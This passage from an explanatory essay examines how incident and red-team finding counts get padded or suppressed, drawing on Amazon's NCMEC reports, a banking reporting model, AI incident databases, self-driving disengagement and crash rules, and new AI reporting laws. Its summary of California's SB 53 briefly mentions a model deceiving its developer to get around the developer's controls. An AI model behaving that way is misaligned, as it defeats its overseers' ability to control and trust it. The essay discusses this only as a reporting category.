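The habit could be valuable even without a measurable drop in accidents. Cooling, who reviewed a large number of studies of near-miss reporting, found too little evidence that the measures companies took after reports had improved their accident records, but concluded that a good reporting culture makes workers more aware of hazards. Rewards for individual reports have less support. Bhattacharya notes that Storgård, Erdogan and Tapaninen (2012), who studied incident reporting in Baltic shipping, found that they mostly added useless reports. (Bonuses for injury-free periods reward silence instead, and have different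 effects.)

### From ships to chatbots

The argument for starting a habit of reporting applies best to people who use AI while doing other work. Like the Dutch operators, a pharmacist who notices that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose and gives the customer the right one may think there is nothing to report, because the problem seems to be over. If the pharmacy asked each pharmacist to report one chatbot error a month for the first six months, it might learn about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of. A professional red team doesn't need this encouragement, because looking for problems is already its job.

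Clients who hire testing firms could easily repeat the oil companies' mistake. If a contract requires 30 findings a month, the firm will probably report about 30, as happened with the near-miss quota at the shipping company, and the client will learn little from the count about how many flaws the model has.

Padding is likely to be a bigger problem in AI testing than on ships. An officer can check a report of a loose handrail by walking over to look at it, but AI findings are rarely that quick to verify. A missed flaw can also do more harm in AI, because it can affect everyone who uses the model rather than one ship's crew.

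The shipping company also had a separate count of incidents to compare with its hazard reports. Many AI developers would struggle to do the same, because much of the harm from a chatbot happens where they can't see it. A developer that set a quota could easily see findings rise, but without a reliable count of harm it couldn't run even Bhattacharya's imperfect test.

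## Why can AI incident counts rise without more harm?

A developer that sets a quota for findings needs a separate count of harm to compare them with. Public counts of AI incidents may not provide one, because they can also rise when a company changes what it reports or when journalists take more interest in AI. In 2025, one of these counts rose more than twentyfold, mostly because of a single company that had no quota.

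### Amazon's million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse online and makes them available to the police. US law requires technology companies to report abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI (programs that produce text, images or video) in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

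Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had gathered images and videos from the public web to train its AI models, and it scanned them for abuse material before using them. When the scan flagged a file, Amazon removed it and sent NCMEC a report.

In July 2025 the New York Times published NCMEC's figures for the first half of the year, 485,000 reports with 380,000 of them from Amazon, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper ran a correction a day later, saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. The correction was still wrong, because Amazon's reports concerned neither AI-generated images nor attempts to create them.

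The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* lists several reasons a company might tick it. A user might have made an abusive image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing image to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it for files found in training data. Companies could explain why in a text box, but Amazon's reports gave almost no details. NCMEC had known the checkbox was ambiguous since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague at Stanford interviewed its staff.

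For six months, journalists and politicians treated the figure as a measure of AI-generated material. The press release for a Senate bill cited the New York Times article as evidence that such material had spread at an alarming rate.

Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn at first concluded that every report described known abuse of real children, because Amazon's scan compared files with a database of such material. But Amazon had also told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned of this only the week before.

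Amazon then had people review the flagged files and reported the results in an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Amazon, 2026). The results corrected the earlier belief that all the reports described known abuse material.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Reports to NCMEC in 2025 with some connection to generative AI |
| 1,098,047 | Amazon's reports from scans of training data |
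| 1,093,671 | Reports that Amazon retracted as false positives |
| 4,376 | Reports that Amazon confirmed as abuse material |
| 0 | Amazon's reports of AI-generated material, according to Amazon |

### The other 400,000 reports

Without Amazon's reports, NCMEC's total for 2025 is about 400,000, still six times the total for 2024. The increase outside Amazon may be steeper. Amazon's AI account sent 30,759 reports in 2024, and if all of them counted as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to about 400,000.

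NCMEC's later breakdown makes it harder to believe that reports of AI-generated abuse material were rare. Pfefferkorn had inferred this, with relief, from the Bloomberg article, in which an NCMEC official said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The breakdown includes more than 7,000 reports of users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, 30,000 of users who tried to make it by uploading a file and typing a prompt, and 145,000 of users who applied AI to an abusive file without a prompt. In another 133,000 cases, NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI.

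These figures suggest a real problem, but they don't show that harm grew sixfold. More people used AI in 2025, and companies may have looked harder for abuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) also notes that the total counts tips, not victims or images.

Companies also failed to label most of the AI-generated files they sent in. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000. At the same time, a million reports about something else inflated the public total.

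### Why Amazon over-reported

Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon meant to game a count, whether to look diligent or for any other reason. It had no quota to meet and earned nothing per report, and the high number made its AI products look unusually prone to producing abuse material. Some companies do use high totals to look diligent. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC complains that many "regularly tout" how many reports they send without mentioning that millions lack basic information.

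The main cause was how Amazon configured its scan, which compared a hash of each file with the hashes of known abuse material. The scan had a threshold, so it must have accepted similar hashes as well as identical ones, whereas the hashes used to remove duplicate attacks from the red-teaming contest matched only exact copies. A loose threshold flags more altered copies of abusive images, but also more innocent pictures.

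The scan wrongly flagged only a tiny share of the files. Amazon says it scanned billions, and if there were two billion, about 1 in 1,800 was a false positive. But abuse material was so rare in the data that 99.6% of the flagged files were innocent. An automated judge that rates attacks on a very safe model has the same problem. Few attacks succeed, so nearly all the successes it records can be mistakes.

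Automation let these mistakes reach NCMEC. Amazon reviewed the training-data matches only after reporting them. At Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers, people check each match, and the service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Checking all 1,098,047 training-data matches at ten seconds each would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Amazon could have afforded that, although such material is distressing to look at.

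The legal duty to report probably also contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Google and OpenAI had the same duty and also reported suspected abuse material from their training data. But NCMEC told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had sent few such reports and had given details that the police could use.

Amazon's reports left out the file, its hash and where it came from, so NCMEC could not trace the material or ask a website to remove it. Amazon's AI account sent an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and about 3,000 a day in 2025. Amazon told Bloomberg that it lacked the information needed for a usable report because of how it obtained the data. Three months later, it told the Senate that it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed files where available, so at least some of the missing information could be found.

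### Fines for silence

Banks have a similar duty to report customers who may be laundering money. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) mathematically models what happens when a government fines banks for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

In the model, a bank handles a payment that may be money laundering. It first decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal of how suspicious the payment is, and then whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering in a payment the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, only the work of writing the report.

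Suppose 10 of every 1,000 payments are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. It flags 9 of the 10 criminal payments and 99 of the 990 legal ones. Of the 108 flagged payments, 1 in 12 is criminal, compared with 1 in 892 of the rest.

Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50, monitoring costs $10 per payment, and the government uncovers 10% of the laundering in unreported payments. If the bank doesn't report a payment that looks innocent, it can expect to lose:

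chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine = 1/892 × 1/10 × fine

This is more than the $50 cost of a report once the fine exceeds $446,000, so it is then cheaper for the bank to report everything.

The fine can also be too low. Monitoring every payment and reporting the suspicious ones costs an average of $15.40 per payment, which is $10 for monitoring plus 10.8% of $50. On 9 payments in 1,000, the bank avoids a 10% chance of being fined, so it saves an average of 0.09% of the fine per payment. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the fine is at least about $17,000.

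| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $17,000 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | None to count |
| $17,000 to $446,000 | Reports suspicious payments | 108 | 8.3% |
| Above $446,000 | Reports every payment | 1,000 | 1% |

In the last row, the government learns nothing from the 1,000 reports, because 1% of the reported payments are criminal, the same share as among all payments. Takáts shows that society is then worse off than with no reporting, because the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork.

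More investigation has the same effect as a higher fine. If the government uncovered 20% of unreported laundering, the upper limit for an effective fine would fall to $223,000, and a $300,000 fine that used to work would start to produce useless reports. Takáts therefore argues that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the government will already investigate those kinds more.

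Cheaper reports make the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to five cents, the bank would report every payment if the fine were above $446. But it would still need a fine of about $11,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, so no fine would lead it to monitor payments and report only the suspicious ones. One of Takáts's remedies is to charge banks a fee for each report.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts notes that in the decade before 2006, American fines rose and banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of its volume stayed stable. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks reported more after inspections,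 and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure helps up to a point, but it counts against the idea that extra pressure always produces useless reports.

### How well the model fits Amazon

The model fits Amazon's incentives fairly well. Amazon could face a penalty for missing a file, while a false report took almost no effort because software wrote it. Amazon said it over-reported to avoid missing something, which is also why banks over-report in the model.

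Takáts assumes that a bank has to examine a payment before reporting it, because the American form requires detailed information. NCMEC, however, accepted reports about files that nobody had looked at. A company in Amazon's position can therefore file many reports without checking the files carefully, which makes over-reporting even easier than in Takáts's model.

The model also does not fully explain why Amazon's reports were useless. About 1 in 250 flagged files were confirmed as abuse material. If Amazon scanned two billion files, the confirmed cases were only about 1 in 460,000 of the total, so a flag made it much more likely that a file was abuse material. But investigators could not act on a flag without the file or its source. Better filtering alone would have left NCMEC with 4,376 accurate reports that it could do little with.

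Amazon's training-data reports also did less damage to NCMEC's other work than the model would predict, because they came from a separate account and NCMEC could tell them apart from other companies' reports. The published total combined them all, so the public could not separate them.

False reports eventually brought Amazon bad publicity and questions from the Senate. The company has since added filters to its scan and promised more detailed reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists Amazon's AI account among twelve accounts whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where an offence took place, but notes significant improvement in early 2026. The timing fits Takáts's argument that useless reports should have consequences for the sender, though Amazon may have made some of these changes without the pressure.

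Laws that require developers to report AI incidents could cause similar floods of reports, especially if a short deadline leaves little time for checking. The risk is greatest where software detects the incidents and the regulator accepts reports with few details.

### How a news story becomes an incident

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news coverage, and their editors decide what to count. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that has grown over time. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current version, dated 1 October.

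When someone submits an article, an editor checks that it describes a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause the event, and that the event did harm or nearly did. The editor then searches the database for the same event and, if it is already there, adds the article to the existing incident as another report. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, the regulator's notice is a second report about the same incident.

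The harm rule excludes many AI mistakes. If a chatbot invents a court case, it normally doesn't count as an incident if a lawyer deletes the case from a draft, but it does if the lawyer files it with a court. The number of these incidents therefore depends on how carefully lawyers check their work as well as how often chatbots invent cases.

The rule for near misses can also change the count when an AI system's behaviour stays the same. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power in time, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A manufacturer that added automatic shutdown to all its robots could lower the count without making dangerous movements rarer.

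Editors need more judgement to record repeated events. They can treat a closely matching event as a variant of a known incident. If nobody knows which system was involved, they usually just link the two incidents as related. They may give a repeated event its own incident record when merging would hide a different victim, place or official response.

Suppose criminals use AI-cloned voices to defraud fifty people, and newspapers describe three of the cases in detail. An editor could record the whole campaign as one incident, the three cases as three, or both, for a total of four. Atherton and McGregor allow both kinds of record when each is useful on its own, but warn editors not to create a record for every target just to raise the count. Honest editors who follow this guidance could still reach different totals.

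*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor as a system that tracks incidents in real time and, unlike the AI Incident Database, takes no submissions from the public. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm or a violation of rights, so it excludes near misses that the database would include.

Any monitor built on news must group articles that describe the same event. It overcounts if it treats two differently worded accounts of one crash as separate events, and undercounts if it merges two similar crashes. Heavy news coverage makes overcounting more likely, because each extra article is another chance to miss a match.

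### Journalists, editors and the totals

The AI Incident Database has grown quickly, whether one counts reports or incidents:

| Date | Reports | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Over 2,000 | Slightly over 400 |
| May 2024 | Not given | 657 |
| September 2024 | Over 3,000 | Over 750 |
| May 2026 | 6,173 | Not given |

The September 2024 figures come from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and the latest come from McGregor's 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. At the 2024 ratio of about four reports per incident, 6,173 reports would mean roughly 1,500 incidents. This is a rough guess, because the ratio depends on how many articles people submit about each event.

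News coverage affects report counts and incident counts differently. If fifty newspapers write about one chatbot scandal, the database may gain fifty reports but only one incident. If journalists start to cover small chatbot errors they used to ignore, the incident count rises too, even if the errors are no more common. Agarwal and Nene found that the most frequent sources were American and British outlets, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. Harm in countries that these outlets rarely cover is less likely to enter the database.

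The total also depends on how much time a few people spend on submissions. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, and Atherton alone had submitted 149, or 23%. The database offers no reward for submissions, so none of the four had a financial reason to pad the count. But the total might have been noticeably lower if Atherton had spent less time on this.

Another public collection, AIAAIC, listed 905 incidents on the day the AI Incident Database had 657. AIAAIC also includes controversies, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an AI model. A newspaper could therefore have reported a figure 38% higher by using AIAAIC instead.

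Editors date an incident by when it happened, if they can, rather than when they added it. This means the annual count for 2024 can keep rising in 2026 as people submit older cases, so a recent year may look safer than it was.

### More incidents, much more use

Even a perfect count of incidents would rise if people used AI more and it failed at the same rate. Total harm would then be greater, although each use would be no more dangerous. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of greater use from any change in the risk of each use by comparing growth in incidents with growth in use. Their incident index combined the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own enforcement. Their index of use combined user numbers, message volumes, computing activity and business spending.

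From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level, while the usage index rose to 19 times its starting level. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two data sources, and missing data partly explained the exception.

This is some evidence that AI has become more reliable per use, but it is weaker than the 44 versions make it look, because they all rely on data from a few sources. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that these sources measure quite different things. The AI Incident Database misses events that nobody writes about. If journalists lost interest in ordinary chatbot errors as AI became familiar, recorded incidents would grow more slowly than use even if reliability had not improved.

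Company figures can rise without more abuse, because a developer that spends more on detecting abuse will find more of it. A single administrative decision can also inflate the figures. When OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, it removed the existing links in bulk. In OpenAI's data for 2024, those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative. Trout and colleagues excluded them because they would have made the 2024 figure more than five times as high.

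## How do targets for few incidents keep reports from being filed?

Incident counts can also fall without any drop in harm. Suppose the pharmacy promises the manager of its chatbot team a bonus if the chatbot causes no more than two incidents in a quarter. She could keep the count that low in several ways without making the chatbot safer, each of which can also happen innocently.

| Method | What she could do | Innocent counterpart |
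|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Stop reading customer complaints | The team has no time to read them |
| Narrowing the definition | Count a wrong dose only if a customer took it | Experts disagree about near misses |
| Downgrading severity | Record a hospital visit as "mild discomfort" | Early reports often lack medical details |
| Merging | File ten wrong doses as one software fault | All ten had the same cause |
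| Delaying | Finish the investigation after the quarter ends | The facts take weeks to establish |
| Leaving out detail | Report a wrong dose but not the illness that followed | The writer didn't know about the illness |

A single report rarely shows which explanation is right, but a pattern across reports can be better evidence, for example if investigations of serious cases keep ending in the first week of a new quarter.

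### Bonuses, contracts and ordinary silence

A bonus for a year without injuries gives every worker on a team, like their manager, a reason to keep injuries unreported. Suppose 20 warehouse workers will each get $500 if nobody reports an injury by the end of December. A worker who sprains a wrist in November and reports it loses $500 and costs the others a total of $9,500. Even a worker willing to give up the money may not report the injury, to avoid disappointing 19 colleagues.

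Once one person reports an injury, the bonus is gone and the others have no financial reason to hide theirs. A jump in reports of minor injuries just after that first report would therefore suggest that people had been hiding them, although an accident can also make everyone more alert.

Many accidents go unreported even where nobody has set a target. The National Academies' review of incident reporting at airports describes a 2010 study by Probst and Estrada. Employees who thought their workplace had a poor safety climate, or whose supervisors were lax about safety rules, left more than three accidents unreported for each one they reported. Employees whose supervisors enforced the rules had far fewer accidents and reported all of them.

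A customer who awards contracts to firms with low accident counts could choose the more dangerous firm. A lax firm with 40 accidents would report about 10, while a strict firm with 20 would report all 20. But the study measured safety climate and enforcement, so it can't show how many more accidents people would hide if a bonus or a contract depended on the count.

The National Academies list other causes of underreporting, including fear of discipline, teasing by colleagues, and confusion about what counts as a near miss. One airport received more reports after it trained its staff, who had not known what to report or how. Public AI incident databases may have a similar problem, since Agarwal and Nene point out that fear of privacy breaches may deter people from reporting. Training would do little for a team that knows the rules and wants its $500 bonus, but abolishing the bonus would not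 address these other causes.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars are the clearest AI example of a public count that companies wanted to keep low. California required companies testing them on its roads to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once.

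The state set no target. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the reports describe each company's own testing and are not direct comparisons between companies (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*). But anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements to rank the companies, and the companies advertised good results. Waymo (2019) announced that its cars had disengaged once every 11,017 miles in 2018 and that its disengagement rate had halved.

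A company can raise its miles per disengagement by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 500 miles in a city centre:

| Suburban miles | City miles | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 105 | 952 |
| 95,000 | 5,000 | 19.5 | 5,128 |

The second company looks more than five times as good with the same car, but it learns much less about driving in cities. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, as saying that companies chose demonstration routes carefully and avoided areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. Vogt knew the industry well, but he was criticising a measure that also ranked his own company, and the quoted remarks include no evidence about particular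 competitors.

A company can also count fewer types of events. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple's test cars drove 24,604 miles and recorded 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, a combined rate of about three per mile. In July 2018, Apple began to report only "important disengagements", defined as those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

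MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compares this rate with one disengagement every 1.1 miles when all disengagements are counted. That figure seems to combine the disengagements and miles from both periods. In the first period alone, the cars disengaged about once every third of a mile, so the reported result improved by a factor of roughly 6,000. The cars may also have improved, but the new definition must account for most of the change. Apple explained the new definition in its report to the DMV, but someone who saw only a ranking could not tell why the number had changed.

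Similarly, some other companies left out manual disengagements that they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) summarises an earlier study in which two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements in California between September 2014 and November 2018. The state's average for those years therefore mostly reflects how those two companies tested and counted disengagements.

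A low count is not necessarily gaming, because the California DMV and Waymo described the reporting rule differently. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company took California's definition to cover only "certain safety-relevant disengagements". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its 2026 rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed Waymo's reading in good faith would have reported fewer events than one that followed the DMV's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also concludes that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports.

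Outsiders could learn little from the reports themselves. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions of what had happened in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. The DMV had not given companies a set list of causes to choose from, so the amount of detail varied widely.

The most worrying incentive was for companies to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Drivers started 86% of the disengagements in those two years, sometimes only out of caution, so waiting could have lowered a company's count. There is no evidence here that any company did this, but it could have caused a crash that hurt other people on the road. Padding a red team's count is less dangerous because it mainly wastes reviewers' time.

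### The rules that replaced them

California dropped disengagement reports in regulations adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV said the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. The new rules require companies to report their total miles and three kinds of event. Some provisions will take effect later than others, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

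| Event | What triggers a report | What may fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | A takeover that the company classes as a precaution |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it | A car that blocks traffic and then moves off by itself |
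| Hard braking | A test car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second | The same braking on a street with a speed limit below 35 miles per hour |

The rule on system failures leaves companies the most discretion. Commenters proposed that it replace disengagement reports, to spare companies the burden of reporting routine events. It should remove a lot of noise, but a company must still decide whether its driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful.

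Immobilisation is easier to verify, because other road users can see a stationary car. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of these stoppages only from news reports and social media. Even so, on a literal reading of the rules, a car that recovered without a human driver would not count as immobilised. When a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo's cars in December 2025, they eventually completed their trips, according to the State Assembly.

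Sensors can measure hard braking without relying on anyone's judgment, but the speed limit in the rule excludes many streets where people walk and cycle. A company could also program its cars to brake slightly more gently, which would lower the count whether it made the ride safer for the car behind or lengthened the stopping distance.

The regulations also set a mileage target. A company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one, and the easiest way to reach that total is to drive in quiet suburbs. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe. This gives the DMV a reason to refuse a company whose experience doesn't match the roads it wants to use.

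### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required crash reports since June 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. NHTSA first amended the order in August 2021. The second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023 and, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), included some changes the industry had wanted from the start. The third took effect on 16 June 2025.

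| Situation | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| A Level 2 car towed away, with no more serious outcome | Report within five days | No report |
| A minor crash of an automated car | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle |
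| A month with nothing to report | Report saying so | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one car | Both report | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give sensible reasons for these changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Duplicate reports sometimes confused its investigators. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

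Crash counts from before and after the June 2025 reporting changes can't be compared directly. If another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. This could noticeably affect the total, because 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, so a company that sends nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report one.

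Other parts of the order make evasion harder. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash because the system switched off at the last moment. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down.

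The order also limits delay. The deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which includes unverified claims in news reports, complaints and lawsuits, so the company can't wait for its own investigation to confirm what happened. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the company can ask NHTSA to keep its written account of the crash confidential, so the public may see less than the regulator does.

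A duty to report crashes on "notice" gives companies less reason to look for them. Lin and colleagues note that companies differ in how much crash information they can obtain. A carmaker whose cars send data after every impact will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it will look worse. The counts also don't adjust for how far the cars have driven, so they can't by themselves show whose cars are safer.

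### Cruise's crash of October 2023

Cruise reported a serious crash but left out the most damaging part, that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise had a lot to lose. In August, its cars had blocked emergency vehicles, one had collided with a fire engine, and the company had agreed to halve its fleet. The State Assembly's account says the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the part that showed the dragging.

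In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

A tally of crashes would not have shown this, because Cruise filed a report and the crash was in the total. Someone had to compare the report with the video to discover the problem.

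California's limited powers may have discouraged companies from being candid about crashes. Before the 2026 regulations, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which for a robotaxi company means losing the business. Now it can instead restrict the number of cars or the area, hours or weather in which they drive. A company that expects a temporary limit on its fleet has less reason to hide a bad crash than one that expects to close.

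### Reporting duties for other AI systems

New laws extend incident reporting from cars to AI in general. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, point out that the EU AI Act's deadlines of 2 to 15 days are too slow for emergencies that need a response within hours. Two US states have set shorter deadlines for some or all cases. The table gives the laws' main terms as passed.

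| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Set by member states | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
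| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act | The code is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duty has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, one of the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
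| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under all four definitions, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident counts, and each definition has terms that it could read narrowly. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a hospital used an AI system to prioritise patients and a patient died after a long wait, the provider could argue that a nurse made the final decision, or that the patient would have died anyway. The provider might be right, but it also has an interest in reaching that conclusion. NHTSA avoids much of this problem by requiring a report whenever somebody alleges that the car contributed to a crash.

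The European definitions also depend on words such as "serious". A provider can call a one-hour payment network outage a serious disruption or a minor one, and the Act can't cover every such case in advance.

Under SB 53, whether an incident must be reported depends even more on the outcome. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore decide, perhaps correctly, that a worrying deception did not raise this risk enough to require a report.

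High reporting thresholds spare regulators many of the worthless reports that heavy penalties can produce, but they also exclude most of the events that people could learn from before anyone is harmed. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a pharmacist noticed in time, none of these laws would require a report. If a customer took the dose and went to hospital, Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot counted as a high-risk system.

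## How can reports be checked and counted so that padding fails?

Suppose the pharmacy's tester reports that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses when customers misspell drug names. Before the pharmacy counts this report, someone has to check that the failure is real, that nobody has already reported it and that it matters. A sound process checks these in stages, each of which can stop a different kind of padding.

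| Stage | What happens to the report | Padding it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | The tester attaches the full log of prompts and answers | Claims with nothing behind them |
| First check | A reviewer spends five minutes on whether the report is complete and relevant | Trivial reports |
| Reproduction | The reviewer runs the prompts again | Invented results and lucky single failures |
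| Grouping | The reviewer looks for other reports with the same root cause | Splitting and duplicates |
| Severity rating | A pharmacist judges how much harm the doses could do | Minor flaws presented as critical |
| Full review | Specialists confirm the cause and choose a fix | Mistakes that got past the earlier stages |
| Appeal | Somebody outside the team hears the tester's objections | None, but it protects honest testers |

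The quick check comes early because full reviews take much longer. If the pharmacy receives 200 reports and a full review takes six hours, reviewing them all takes 1,200 hours. If a five-minute check removes 150 of them, the total falls to about 317 hours. At the DEF CON bounty in 2024, McGregor and colleagues gave a report a full review only after it had passed quicker checks.

Reports of the same problem are grouped before they are rated for severity, because a minor problem can be serious if it keeps recurring. A Norwegian offshore company ignored more than 20 separate reports about one piece of equipment after rating each of them as minor.

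### Complete logs and repeated trials

A tester who chooses which answers to submit can make almost any chatbot look bad. Suppose the pharmacy claims that its chatbot gives the right dose at least 95% of the time, and the tester submits 20 wrong answers. If there are 1,000 questions in her log, the error rate is 2%, which is consistent with the claim. If there are only 200, the rate is 10%, and a chatbot that just met the claim would give 20 or more wrong answers in only about 3 of every 1,000 such tests.

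The DEF CON software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts to produce a bad answer. But checking the records was slow because participants had no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues consider such labels the most powerful improvement they could make. With labels, a reviewer could draw 20 answers at random and check whether the tester had judged them fairly. The automated scoring tools they tried were more confusing than useful.

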